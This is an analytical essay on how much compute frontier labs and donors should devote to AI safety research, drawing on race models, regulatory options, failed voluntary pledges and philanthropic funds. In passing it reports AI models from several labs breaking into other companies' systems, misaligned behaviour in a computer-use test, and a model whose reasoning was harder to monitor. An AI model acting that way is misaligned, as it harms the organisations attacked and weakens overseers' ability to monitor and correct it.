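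The flip point depends on how the lab divides its compute today. If a lab spends more than 64 percent of its compute on capability research, losing a percentage point slows that research so little that it is the better place to take compute from in every case. Gan argues that Anthropic is probably such a lab, since at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But that figure includes free users. Tom's Hardware puts the share for training, research and internal use at 66 percent or more. If 6 percent of that was safety work, the share for capability research could be as low as 62 percent, and lower still if staff's ordinary use of Claude is excluded. These figures put Anthropic near the 64 percent threshold but don't show whether it is above or below.

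Two other considerations favour taking the compute from capability research. First, the size of the increase matters because each percentage point taken from customers hurts them more than the last. Once they have lost about 30 percent of the value of their service, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less value, however useful the freed chips would be. Second, Gan cites estimates of how buyers respond to the price of AI services. Read literally, they imply that the value of extra compute to customers falls much faster than his square-root assumption allows, which would favour capability research as the source by an enormous margin.

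The moral arguments support the same conclusion. A lab owes safety work because it builds dangerous systems, and it uses the compute in its capability budget to build them. The lab can fairly ask customers to wait for answers, but they didn't decide to train the next model.

### What each share would cost Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of what each share would cost. The table applies 6, 20 and 33 percent to the $5.93 billion of non-customer compute that Tom's Hardware estimates for the first half of 2026.

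| Safety's share of non-customer compute | Cost over six months | Increase over 6% | Share of all Anthropic's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $0.36 billion | None | 4% |
| 20% | $1.19 billion | $0.83 billion | 13% |
| 33% | $1.96 billion | $1.60 billion | 22% |

The percentages are shares of different things, so they don't apply exactly to this total. Anthropic's 6 percent was a share of research compute in one week of July. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge applied to all the compute it had secured by 2023, including what it would use to serve customers. The one-third proposal is about research budgets, so it would add a third of the research payroll to the cost. The $5.93 billion is a minimum, and it includes chips that staff use for ordinary office tasks.

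According to Gan, the company spent $5.56 billion on compute in the second quarter, four times as much as a year earlier. At that rate, a third of non-customer compute would cost about $4.9 billion a year if the split between uses stayed the same.

Under the AI Futures Project's minimums, safety research would have received $2.24 billion in the half-year. Spending on capability research would have changed more, falling from as much as $5.6 billion to about $450 million.

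A lab can provide these sums without new spending by moving chips it already rents from one team to another. If Anthropic took the additional $1.6 billion from capability research, that research would have about 29 percent less compute and, on Gan's square-root assumption, run about 16 percent slower. Taking the same amount from paying customers would remove two thirds of the $2.38 billion in compute that served them. Each dollar of that compute brought in nearly $7 of revenue on average, so the company could lose up to $11 billion of revenue in six months. (The real loss would be smaller, since it would drop its least profitable work first and could raise prices.) Such a loss would be very painful for a company that, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026), made an operating loss of $693 million in the period.

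Slower capability research has a commercial cost too. Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026). A lab that slowed down alone could lose customers to a rival with a newer model. If a rule slowed every lab, each would lose less.

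### Is a fixed share the right rule?

A fixed share of compute is easy to state, and a lab can't argue each month for an exception. It also takes effect before anyone agrees on how dangerous a model is. But safety research also needs resources other than compute.

Some safety learning takes time because researchers may have to watch a deployed model for months before they see how it fails. Gan's baseline assumes that half of all safety learning requires no dedicated compute. If the true figure is nine tenths, raising the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent speeds up learning by only 7 percent, and the better policy is to slow capability research to allow time for the learning that doesn't depend on compute. A lab in that position could give a third of its compute to safety and still be advancing capabilities much too fast.

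Some safety work needs people as well as compute. If a lab raised safety's share of its compute from 6 to 33 percent without hiring or moving staff, each safety researcher would have to find good uses for more than five times as much compute. AI agents could use some of it, if the researchers can check the results. The draft prospectus acknowledges that safety research competes with model development for skilled researchers as well as for compute and money. A rule that covered only compute would let a lab keep its best people on capabilities.

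Returns also fall as the share grows. On Gan's curve, going from 5 to 20 percent of all compute makes learning 50 percent faster, and the next 13 points add only another 29. He also tries a flatter curve, on which going from 5 to 33 percent makes learning only 23 percent faster. Nobody knows which curve is closer to the truth, so the exact number in any rule is partly arbitrary. The case for going above Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute is much stronger than the case for stopping at exactly a third.

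A lab required to give 20 percent of its compute to safety could also go from 6 percent to 20 without reallocating any compute, by relabeling 14 percentage points of capability research as safety research. This would be hard to check at present. Gan notes that Anthropic says in its registration statement that it manages compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and that its 6 percent figure relies on best-effort labels.

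The AI Futures Project proposes requiring labs either to publish the code and results of everything they run on their safety allocation, with a few exceptions approved by auditors, or to donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits. No one would then have to judge what the research is for, because a lab that used the allocation for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But the rule could make the research worse. Labs won't want to run published experiments on their real production code, because doing so would give away secrets, and safety findings from a simplified system may not hold for the real one. Alternatively, the group suggests that auditors check that the work is safety research and estimate how much it would improve the lab's own models, and that regulators adjust the minimum allocation accordingly.

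Even if labs labelled their safety research honestly, it could also improve capabilities. Gan models a regulator that must choose a fixed rule without knowing whether this happens. In the worst case, the chance of catastrophe is 5.9 percentage points higher than if the regulator had known. Not knowing how productive safety research is makes almost no difference, because much the same rule is best either way.

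The most basic objection is that a fixed share doesn't depend on how dangerous a lab's models are. A lab with harmless models would owe the same fraction as one whose models break into other companies' systems. The Institute for Progress avoids this by waiting for a threshold, an approach that gives up little if the danger never comes. But safety knowledge takes months to build. On Gan's formulas, a lab that raises its safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent at once lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent, while waiting until month 12 of the takeoff period lowers it only to about 71 percent. The institute itself asks how long policymakers would have to decide if progress stays exponential. A threshold would have to trigger well before the danger arrives, when the evidence is still disputable.

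The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each lab's risk, and the government would require it to stay below a ceiling, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A lab could meet the ceiling by choosing safer but less efficient designs, monitoring its agents more closely or withdrawing a model that misbehaved, none of which has to count as safety research. But the group warns that assessors could be wrong, that labs would pressure them, and that a government could use their judgments to punish a company it disliked. A ceiling on near-term risk might also do little for long-term alignment research, because that work wouldn't change next month's estimate.

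A minimum share makes up for that last weakness by protecting research whose benefits are years away. The ceiling deals with a model that is too dangerous now, so the two rules work better together than either does alone. The minimum could start low, as the AI Futures Project suggests, and rise as auditors learn what the money buys. This would avoid committing labs to a number that nobody can defend yet.

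However, the ceiling has to be much stricter than the group's example of 1 percent a month. The group chose that figure by asking what the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China, and it assumed three frontier companies. The total risk would still be about 40 percent. The group points out that American aviation rules allow no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A lab that believed the risk was 75 percent, or even 25 percent, would have to hold the model back, because devoting any of the shares in the table to safety wouldn't justify the remaining risk to the people exposed.

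## Will labs spend enough without being made to?

If labs chose to spend enough on safety, governments would not need to set a minimum share or a risk ceiling. But even a lab that sincerely wants every lab to spend more can lose ground to competitors if it raises its own spending first.

### Why two labs can both underspend

Suppose two equally good labs are competing for a market worth $100 billion. Each can spend a lot or a little on safety. If they choose the same, each has an even chance of winning the market. If only one skimps, it finishes sooner and has an 80 percent chance of winning. The chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing to win is 10 percent if both spend a lot, 25 percent if only one does, and 40 percent if neither does. The table shows what each lab can expect to earn, in billions of dollars.

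| | Lab B spends a lot | Lab B spends little |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A spends a lot** | A 45, B 45 | A 15, B 60 |
| **Lab A spends little** | A 60, B 15 | A 30, B 30 |

If both labs spend a lot, for example, the market has a 90 percent chance of surviving, and each lab then has a 50 percent chance of winning it. Those odds are worth $45 billion to each lab.

Lab A earns more by skimping on alignment research, whatever Lab B does. It gets 60 instead of 45 if B spends a lot, and 30 instead of 15 if B spends little. Lab B faces the same payoffs, so both skimp and earn 30, although each would earn 45 if both spent a lot. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

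The dilemma disappears if skimping doesn't help much. If the lab that skimped won less than 60 percent of the time, each lab would earn more by spending a lot, whatever the other did. So the argument that labs will underspend depends on how much a head start is worth. It is worth less when customers can easily change to a later model.

Whether labs spend enough also depends on what they care about besides their earnings, which are all the table counts. A lab that treated a catastrophe as costing it another $100 billion or more, on top of the lost market, would have no reason to skimp on alignment research. For the $10 trillion harm used earlier to illustrate Hand's formula, that means caring about just 1 percent of the damage. Companies whose leaders talk about extinction still race, perhaps because they think a rival's victory would be a disaster too.

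### What the formal models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes that belief in a model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

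If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

where n is the number of teams and s can't exceed 1. With μ at 1 and full enmity, two teams have a 50 percent chance of disaster and five have an 80 percent chance. Halving the enmity removes the danger entirely for two teams, and lowers it to 60 percent for five. Amodei gives as one reason against a pause that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", in his November essay. In this model, that attitude makes a team take more risks, however justified the attitude is.

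The model assumes that each unit of safety slows a lab by the same amount, which is too pessimistic about work such as better monitoring. It also assumes that only the winning lab can cause a disaster, but AI models from several labs broke into other companies in 2026.

More competitors generally make things worse in later models too. According to Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Gan's paper on compute adds that the firms in that model choose only once, so they can't react as the race develops.

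Gan's own race model has three labs and the same takeoff period as his single-lab model. A catastrophe at any lab destroys everyone's stake. If they all survive, one lab wins a prize worth half the industry's value, and a lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning it. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers H, the total hazard, by at least 0.083. Under a rule binding all three labs, the delay would be worthwhile for them if H fell by at least 0.0025. Most of the difference comes from the prize, and a smaller part from each lab counting only a third of the danger that its speed adds.

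| Gan's scenario | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but a head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures can't prove that the prize drives real labs, because Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then sets the importance of a head start at the level that would make them do so. His common rule also maximises the labs' own payoffs and ignores what customers lose by waiting, so 69 months isn't a recommendation. The more useful result is that restraint by one lab achieves much less than the same restraint by all labs, because its rivals only partly slow down in response.

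Firms can sometimes restrain themselves without a rule. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can each pause or race while safety knowledge advances steadily. When the firms are level, both pause if their capabilities are only a little beyond what is safe, but both race if their capabilities are far beyond it, presumably because safety would take too long to catch up. Restraint therefore fails when it matters most. The firms may race even if safety research moves almost as fast as they can. So money for alignment research can't be relied on to end a race, though it may make the race less dangerous.

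### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

It might seem that labs would buy more safety if chips cost less. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that it depends on how quickly safety gets harder as models improve. In their model, each lab buys compute and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α / p^θ

Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of compute spent on performance and safety, and A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to compute. The important term is θ, which measures how much harder a better model is to make safe. The lab's odds of avoiding a disaster are s to 1.

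For identical labs, cheaper compute raises safety if θ is below α/β and lowers it if θ is above. Suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute, so the dividing line is θ = 1. A lab with 4 to 1 odds of avoiding a disaster has a 20 percent chance of causing one. If it quadruples its compute for both safety and performance, that chance falls to about 15 percent when θ is one half. When θ is 2, it rises to 33 percent, because the better performance adds more risk than the extra safety work removes.

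Nobody has measured θ for frontier models, and the evidence is mixed. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, misaligned behaviour in one of OpenAI's computer-use tests fell from 18.8 percent of outcomes with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 percent with the more capable Astra. That suggests a low θ. But OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor, so it is less clear whether the improvement is real.

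If only one lab gets cheaper compute, the effect depends on the size of the subsidy. A subsidy large enough to leave rivals unable to compete makes disaster very unlikely, because the favoured lab no longer needs to rush. A modest subsidy can do harm, even if it goes to a lab somewhat more careful than the others, because rivals may cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims on many sets of numbers but didn't prove them, and they left out skilled staff and the possibility of new labs joining the race. Still, their results suggest that a donor or cloud company may not make the world safer by offering cheap chips to the lab it trusts most.

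### Two promises that didn't hold

In 2023, OpenAI pledged to give a new team called Superalignment 20 percent of the company's existing compute over four years to work on controlling superhuman AI. The pledge is a useful test of voluntary commitments because it included a number.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got close to that amount, according to half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with its work. They said managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, including spare capacity handed out between quarterly budgets. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 less than a year after announcing it. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Its leaders replied to Leike that safety work had to keep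 rising to match the stakes of each new model, and they stressed testing the models they were developing.

In April 2026, The New Yorker published a long investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #16*. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an online summary that appears to draw on the investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1 to 2 percent, often on the oldest hardware. That figure is second-hand, but it fits what Kahn's sources told him.

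One of those sources said that nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. This vagueness gave researchers very little to rely on. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team 1 percent and still claimed to be on schedule when it disbanded the team.

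In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever other companies did. Semafor reported at the time that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the two-lab game, an unconditional pledge commits a lab to earning 15 when it could earn 30, so a company has an obvious reason to want out of it. But under the new condition, Anthropic need not pause in a close race, which is where the models predict the most danger. Amodei says leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

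He still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. In his response to the essay, Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why the company would notice in time. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

The best evidence against this pessimism is Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay its next model by at least six weeks. The company said it would wait beyond January if it wasn't satisfied with safety progress by then. It moved more than 100 employees to safety work, including some senior technical leaders, after dozens of others had already moved. Mathur also reports that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive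 models. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later ones more capable. According to Scripps News, it also paused the general release of new advanced models.

No law required any of this, and Amodei says no incident prompted it. Six weeks is a real sacrifice if rivals are only a few months behind. But WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, progress that used to take a year takes six months, or seven and a half with the six weeks added, so the company is still moving much faster than in 2025.

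Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. Anthropic itself also decides when the safety work is good enough and which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait. It kept releasing products, including new versions of its top models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. The delay wasn't entirely new, because the prospectus filed in October had already disclosed one of "more than a month" as a risk to investors. That disclosure partly supports Anthropic, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay is probably real, though outsiders can't tell how long it would have been without the announcement.

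Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day. Index funds had to buy the stock at the close, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay, though it suggests they weren't badly frightened by it. If investors and customers tolerate this much caution, labs can be more cautious than the two-lab game implies.

Amodei doesn't think such steps are enough. He argues that even if most frontier developers follow safety standards, one that doesn't can put the public at risk, so he wants legislation that binds them all. Mowshowitz similarly concludes from the prospectus that, beyond admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic intends to slow down in earnest only if the rest of the industry does.

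### The charge of self-interest

Some critics think companies ask for regulation to hurt their competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused an Anthropic co-founder of "regulatory capture", getting the government to write rules that protect a company from its rivals. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) reports the accusation but thinks Anthropic's leaders believe what they say.

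Researcher Kristy Loke told Tom's Hardware that the timing of the calls to slow down was "very suspicious", because cheap Chinese models with openly published weights are undercutting American ones. In a September report, Mozilla put those models just over four months behind the leading closed models. Loke thinks the companies have both safety concerns and commercial ones. Max von Thun, of the Open Markets Institute, also accepts that many of the safety concerns are genuine, but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

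The motives behind a proposed rule are hard to establish, but its effects are easier to judge. Amodei proposes that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model for research on its successors. That would hurt Anthropic, whose business plan relies on AI improving AI. Expensive audits would burden a small company more than one with $131 billion in cash. A company can be sincere in proposing both, but legislators should be more suspicious of the audit proposal and might exempt small developers whose models aren't dangerous.

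Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Ways to bind the labs

| Means | What someone must verify | Who could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety share | How a lab divides its compute, and whether its safety research deserves the name | Labs that relabel capability research |
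| Tax on chips | How many chips a lab buys or rents, and where | Labs that use data centres abroad |
| Liability | That the model caused the harm and, in most cases, that the lab was careless | Labs worth less than the damage |
| Audits | That auditors see what employees see | Labs that withhold records or pick lenient auditors |
| Disclosure of safety spending | That every lab uses the same categories and totals | Labs that count generously |
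| Agreements between labs | When rivals train models, and with how much compute | Labs that never sign, and signatories that train in secret |

Besides the problem of relabelling, a minimum share for safety may lead labs to race harder. In Gan's model of a race between three labs, when all three must give 25 percent of their compute to safety, they raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent, but it would have fallen to 46 percent if they had kept capability research at 50 percent. Real labs couldn't go that far because they need paying customers, but a minimum for safety still works better with a maximum for capability research.

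A tax on chips is easier to check, because chips are physical objects sold with invoices. Its effect on safety depends on θ, which measures how much harder better models are to make safe. If they are much harder, a tax helps by holding back performance. If not, it mostly makes safety research more expensive. A tax that raised costs for labs that rent chips but not for those that make their own could also do harm, much as a modest subsidy can. Exempting safety research would fix part of the problem, but it would bring back the dispute over what counts as safety research.

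Even if the tax didn't change what labs do, it would raise money that a government could give to alignment researchers outside them. A 10 percent tax on Anthropic's compute spending would have raised about $2.2 billion a year at the rate of the second quarter of 2026, roughly three times the earlier estimate of what the company spends on safety compute.

Liability can't give a lab a full incentive to prevent damage that exceeds what the lab is worth. It can still make labs more careful about smaller harms, and Amodei says that following an AI law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for carelessness.

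Audits have progressed furthest in practice. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in his model each lab still gains as much as before from racing. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz says they haven't fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. An auditor that can't block a training run or publish what it finds has little power over a lab that ignores it.

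Disclosure could help even without penalties. If Amodei is right that recruits push labs to copy each other's good practices, publishing a comparable safety share would give those recruits better evidence than reputation. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, telling teams about capabilities raises the danger. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent once each team learns its own capability, and it is also 67 percent if every team knows every team's capability. By contrast, Jensen and colleagues cite work by Emery-Xu and others in which publishing capabilities reduces risk, except in very fierce races where cutting corners almost guarantees a win. None of these findings is a reason against publishing safety budgets, so regulators could start with those.

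Labs could also hold each other to an agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests coordinating on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. Sharing research is easier than agreeing to slow down, which gives every signatory a reason to cheat. In the two-lab game, a lab that cheats earns an extra $15 billion. If the labs compete again in later markets and the rival responds by skimping too, the cheating lab earns $15 billion less each time than if both had kept the agreement. Cheating doesn't pay if the rival notices at once and the labs expect to compete at least twice more. If the rival takes three rounds to notice, the cheating lab has already gained $45 billion. If the first lab to build very powerful AI wins everything, there are no later rounds, so the threat of retaliation can't deter cheating.

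An agreement among competitors to hold back products is also what competition authorities exist to prevent, which is why von Thun worries about a cartel. A government could reduce both problems by setting and enforcing the terms itself. An American rule would not bind foreign labs, which is why Amodei also wants coordination with China.

### What the law requires now

No AI law in force appears to require a lab to spend any particular amount on safety. The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, protect them against hackers and report serious incidents. These tasks cost money, but a lab could complete them all while reducing the share of its compute that goes to safety. California's SB 53 led Anthropic to write a compliance framework, but Mowshowitz points out that the company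 treats a separate policy as the real one.

Congress has passed little AI legislation, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. The White House may resist one.

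Amodei wants the law to block labs from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. His proposals don't include a minimum budget, but a lab under that rule would have to spend whatever the improvements cost or not build the model.

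## How much should wealthy donors give, and how fast?

Donors can give without waiting for Congress to act or for a rival lab to go first. They also have far more money than they did a few years ago. Two charitable funds tied to frontier labs together hold shares worth more than $250 billion, but almost none of that wealth has reached alignment researchers yet.

### What donors hold and what they have paid

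Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people and organisations into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

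A commitment is a promise to pay, often over several years. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control models that may be misaligned, is due to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to get $68 million over three. Only part of the total committed pays for alignment research. The clearest example is Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The Resolution and Redwood grants add up to at least $230 million.

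Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity, according to Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). He gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of several funders that together gave more than $30 million to FAR.AI, a safety research lab (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Donors like Tallinn are useful partly because a group that Coefficient Giving turns down can apply to them instead.

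The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is much richer. Its stake of about 26 percent was worth around $130 billion in October 2025. By the end of that year its assets had reached $167 billion, including rights to further shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, a tiny sum next to its assets, but it had only $14 million on hand when the year began. It has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. The approved sum is about 0.6 percent of its assets.

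Much of this money has other purposes. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets in *Public Data for Health*. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 local nonprofits that will share $50 million to explore uses of AI. Alignment grants would fit best in the foundation's AI Resilience programme, which supports technical ways to reduce AI's risks. The reported totals don't show how much has gone to alignment.

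Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to the newer Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a baseline. If the fund is the public benefit subsidiary that received 847 million shares, it held about $90 billion at the end of November.

In June, Fortune (2026) reported a $200 million commitment to a programme on AI and work, four months before Anthropic announced the fund. People sometimes mistakenly describe the programme as the fund's first grant. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) lists the programme's five research areas, all of which concern the economy, such as income support for displaced workers, and none of which is alignment. Anthropic says it keeps safety research inside the company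 because that work has commercial as well as public value.

| Donor | Assets | Commitments | Grants awarded or paid | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 for AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | More than $8 billion directed to all causes since 2014 | At least $230 million in recent commitments |
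| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | $1 billion in eight months of 2026 | $41 million awarded in 2025, several hundred million paid since | Not separated in the reported totals |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $90 billion | 5 percent of Anthropic's shares, possibly more later | None announced | None announced |

No payout rule requires either of the two big funds to spend quickly. American private foundations must distribute at least 5 percent of their endowment a year, which would be $4.5 billion for a fund with $90 billion. Anthropic's fund is a limited liability company, so it is exempt from that rule and has to disclose less, according to an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted in the story, said the announcement was more a plan to act later than a present action. The OpenAI Foundation isn't a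 private foundation either. If the 5 percent rule applied to it, it would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year.

According to a widely shared estimate by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe, reported by KSL, the valuations of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy for all causes, including giving by the companies' founders and staff. If 5 percent of that went to AI safety, it would provide about $1.85 billion a year, nearly twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

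### Spend now or invest?

A donor who waits can invest the money and learn which projects work, but money given after dangerous AI systems arrive may be useless. Cook and Corlouer modeled this choice in 2022 for donors concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

Their model has a single donor who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the donor spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and the rest earns a return. Research and influence build up over time, though both can also lose value, for example when new methods make old findings irrelevant. Together they determine how prepared the world is. The model then adds up, over all future years,

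(chance that AGI arrives that year) × (chance that it goes well, given how prepared the world is by then)

and finds the spending plan that makes the total as large as possible. The user chooses the arrival dates, the difficulty of making AGI safe, the return on investments and how fast returns to spending diminish.

Diminishing returns are the reason not to spend everything at once. Suppose a donor divides a budget between two years and progress in each year grows with the square root of the spending. An even split produces 41 percent more progress than spending it all in one year. But suppose there is a chance q that work done in the second year will come too late. The best fraction to spend in the first year is then

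1 / (1 + (1 − q)²)

With q at 50 percent, the donor should spend 80 percent of the budget in the first year.

Cook and Corlouer recommended spending at least 5 percent of the capital each year, and up to 35 percent if AGI would probably arrive by 2030 and be hard to make safe. In an intermediate case, the best average rate for the rest of the decade was about 12 percent. They estimated that donors were spending at most 3 percent at the time.

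They claimed that the best plan would generally do 5 to 35 percent better than continuing to spend at roughly the old rate. The gain is relative, so a 35 percent improvement would raise a 40 percent chance of success to 54 percent. The table shows their results relative to a plan that always spends 2 percent on research and 2 percent on influence.

| Median arrival of AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Safety is hard |
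|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 37.6% | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| 2040 | 18.4% | 14.9% | 5.9% |
| 2050 | 11.8% | 12.0% | 1.6% |

In the hard cases the gains are small because even a well-timed budget leaves success unlikely. The model's results are also less reliable than their precision suggests. One reviewer found that the value of last-minute spending depended on whether the user entered money in dollars or in millions of dollars, and thought the errors made the figures unreliable. The main results assume no last-minute spending, so this error shouldn't affect them. A bigger problem is that each real donor controls only part of the budget, has to guess what the others will do, and may be tempted to let them pay. The model also assumes that donors can always find another project that is only slightly worse than the last. But the good projects might run out, and spending far beyond that point could damage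 the field's reputation or attract people who mainly want the money.

Its earliest main case has AGI arriving in 2030, which was eight years away in 2022 but is about four years away in December 2026. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking thinks transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) may arrive within the next few years, but calls such projections uncertain. Before any investment gains, a donor who spends 12 percent of a fund each year still has 68 percent of it after three years, while one who spends 35 percent a year has 27 percent left. Spending 12 percent a year is therefore too slow for someone who expects AGI by 2030, and even 35 percent may not be the maximum.

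Shares in AI companies complicate this advice because they can rise much faster than ordinary investments. Anthropic was worth close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026 and $1.5 trillion when it began trading, so a donor who sold early would have had less to give. But these shares are likely to rise most when AI is advancing quickly, which is when the least time is left to use the money. They could also crash before the donor sells. Donors who hold them for a later emergency should at least sell enough now to cover the grants they have already promised.

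### How much can the field use?

The case for giving quickly is weaker if nobody can use the money. Coefficient Giving says it has more promising projects than people to work on them. *Project Tailwind*, its call for founders of new AI safety organisations, names top talent as the bottleneck. The project offers rewards for successful referrals and plans pitch days and workshops.

More money can't produce experienced researchers quickly, because newcomers need someone to teach them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field has 200 people who can mentor, that each can train two newcomers, and that training takes two years. The field can employ 600 people now and 1,800 in two years, when the newcomers can teach too. At $1 million a year for each person, including compute, it can use $600 million now and $1.8 billion in two years. Giving it $1.8 billion immediately might just raise salaries.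 But if nobody pays for the first 400 newcomers, the field won't be able to use the larger sum later. Coefficient Giving similarly argues for funding organisations now, because they need time to hire and plan.

Hiring from the labs is faster. Project Tailwind's backers think many people at frontier AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. Some of those people already do safety research, so moving them to a nonprofit adds no safety researchers unless the lab replaces them. The move can still be worthwhile if they can study questions the lab discouraged or publish results it would have kept secret.

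Donors can spend large sums on compute without needing as many people, especially now that AI agents can do some of the research. Coefficient Giving encourages groups to ask for bigger compute budgets. A donor can rent chips for experiments on openly published models, but experiments on unreleased models still need a lab's consent.

Grantmakers are also short of staff. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. It has responded by making larger grants and cutting steps from its reviews. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. This speed saves researchers time, but because grants are larger, one hurried misjudgment can waste far more money.

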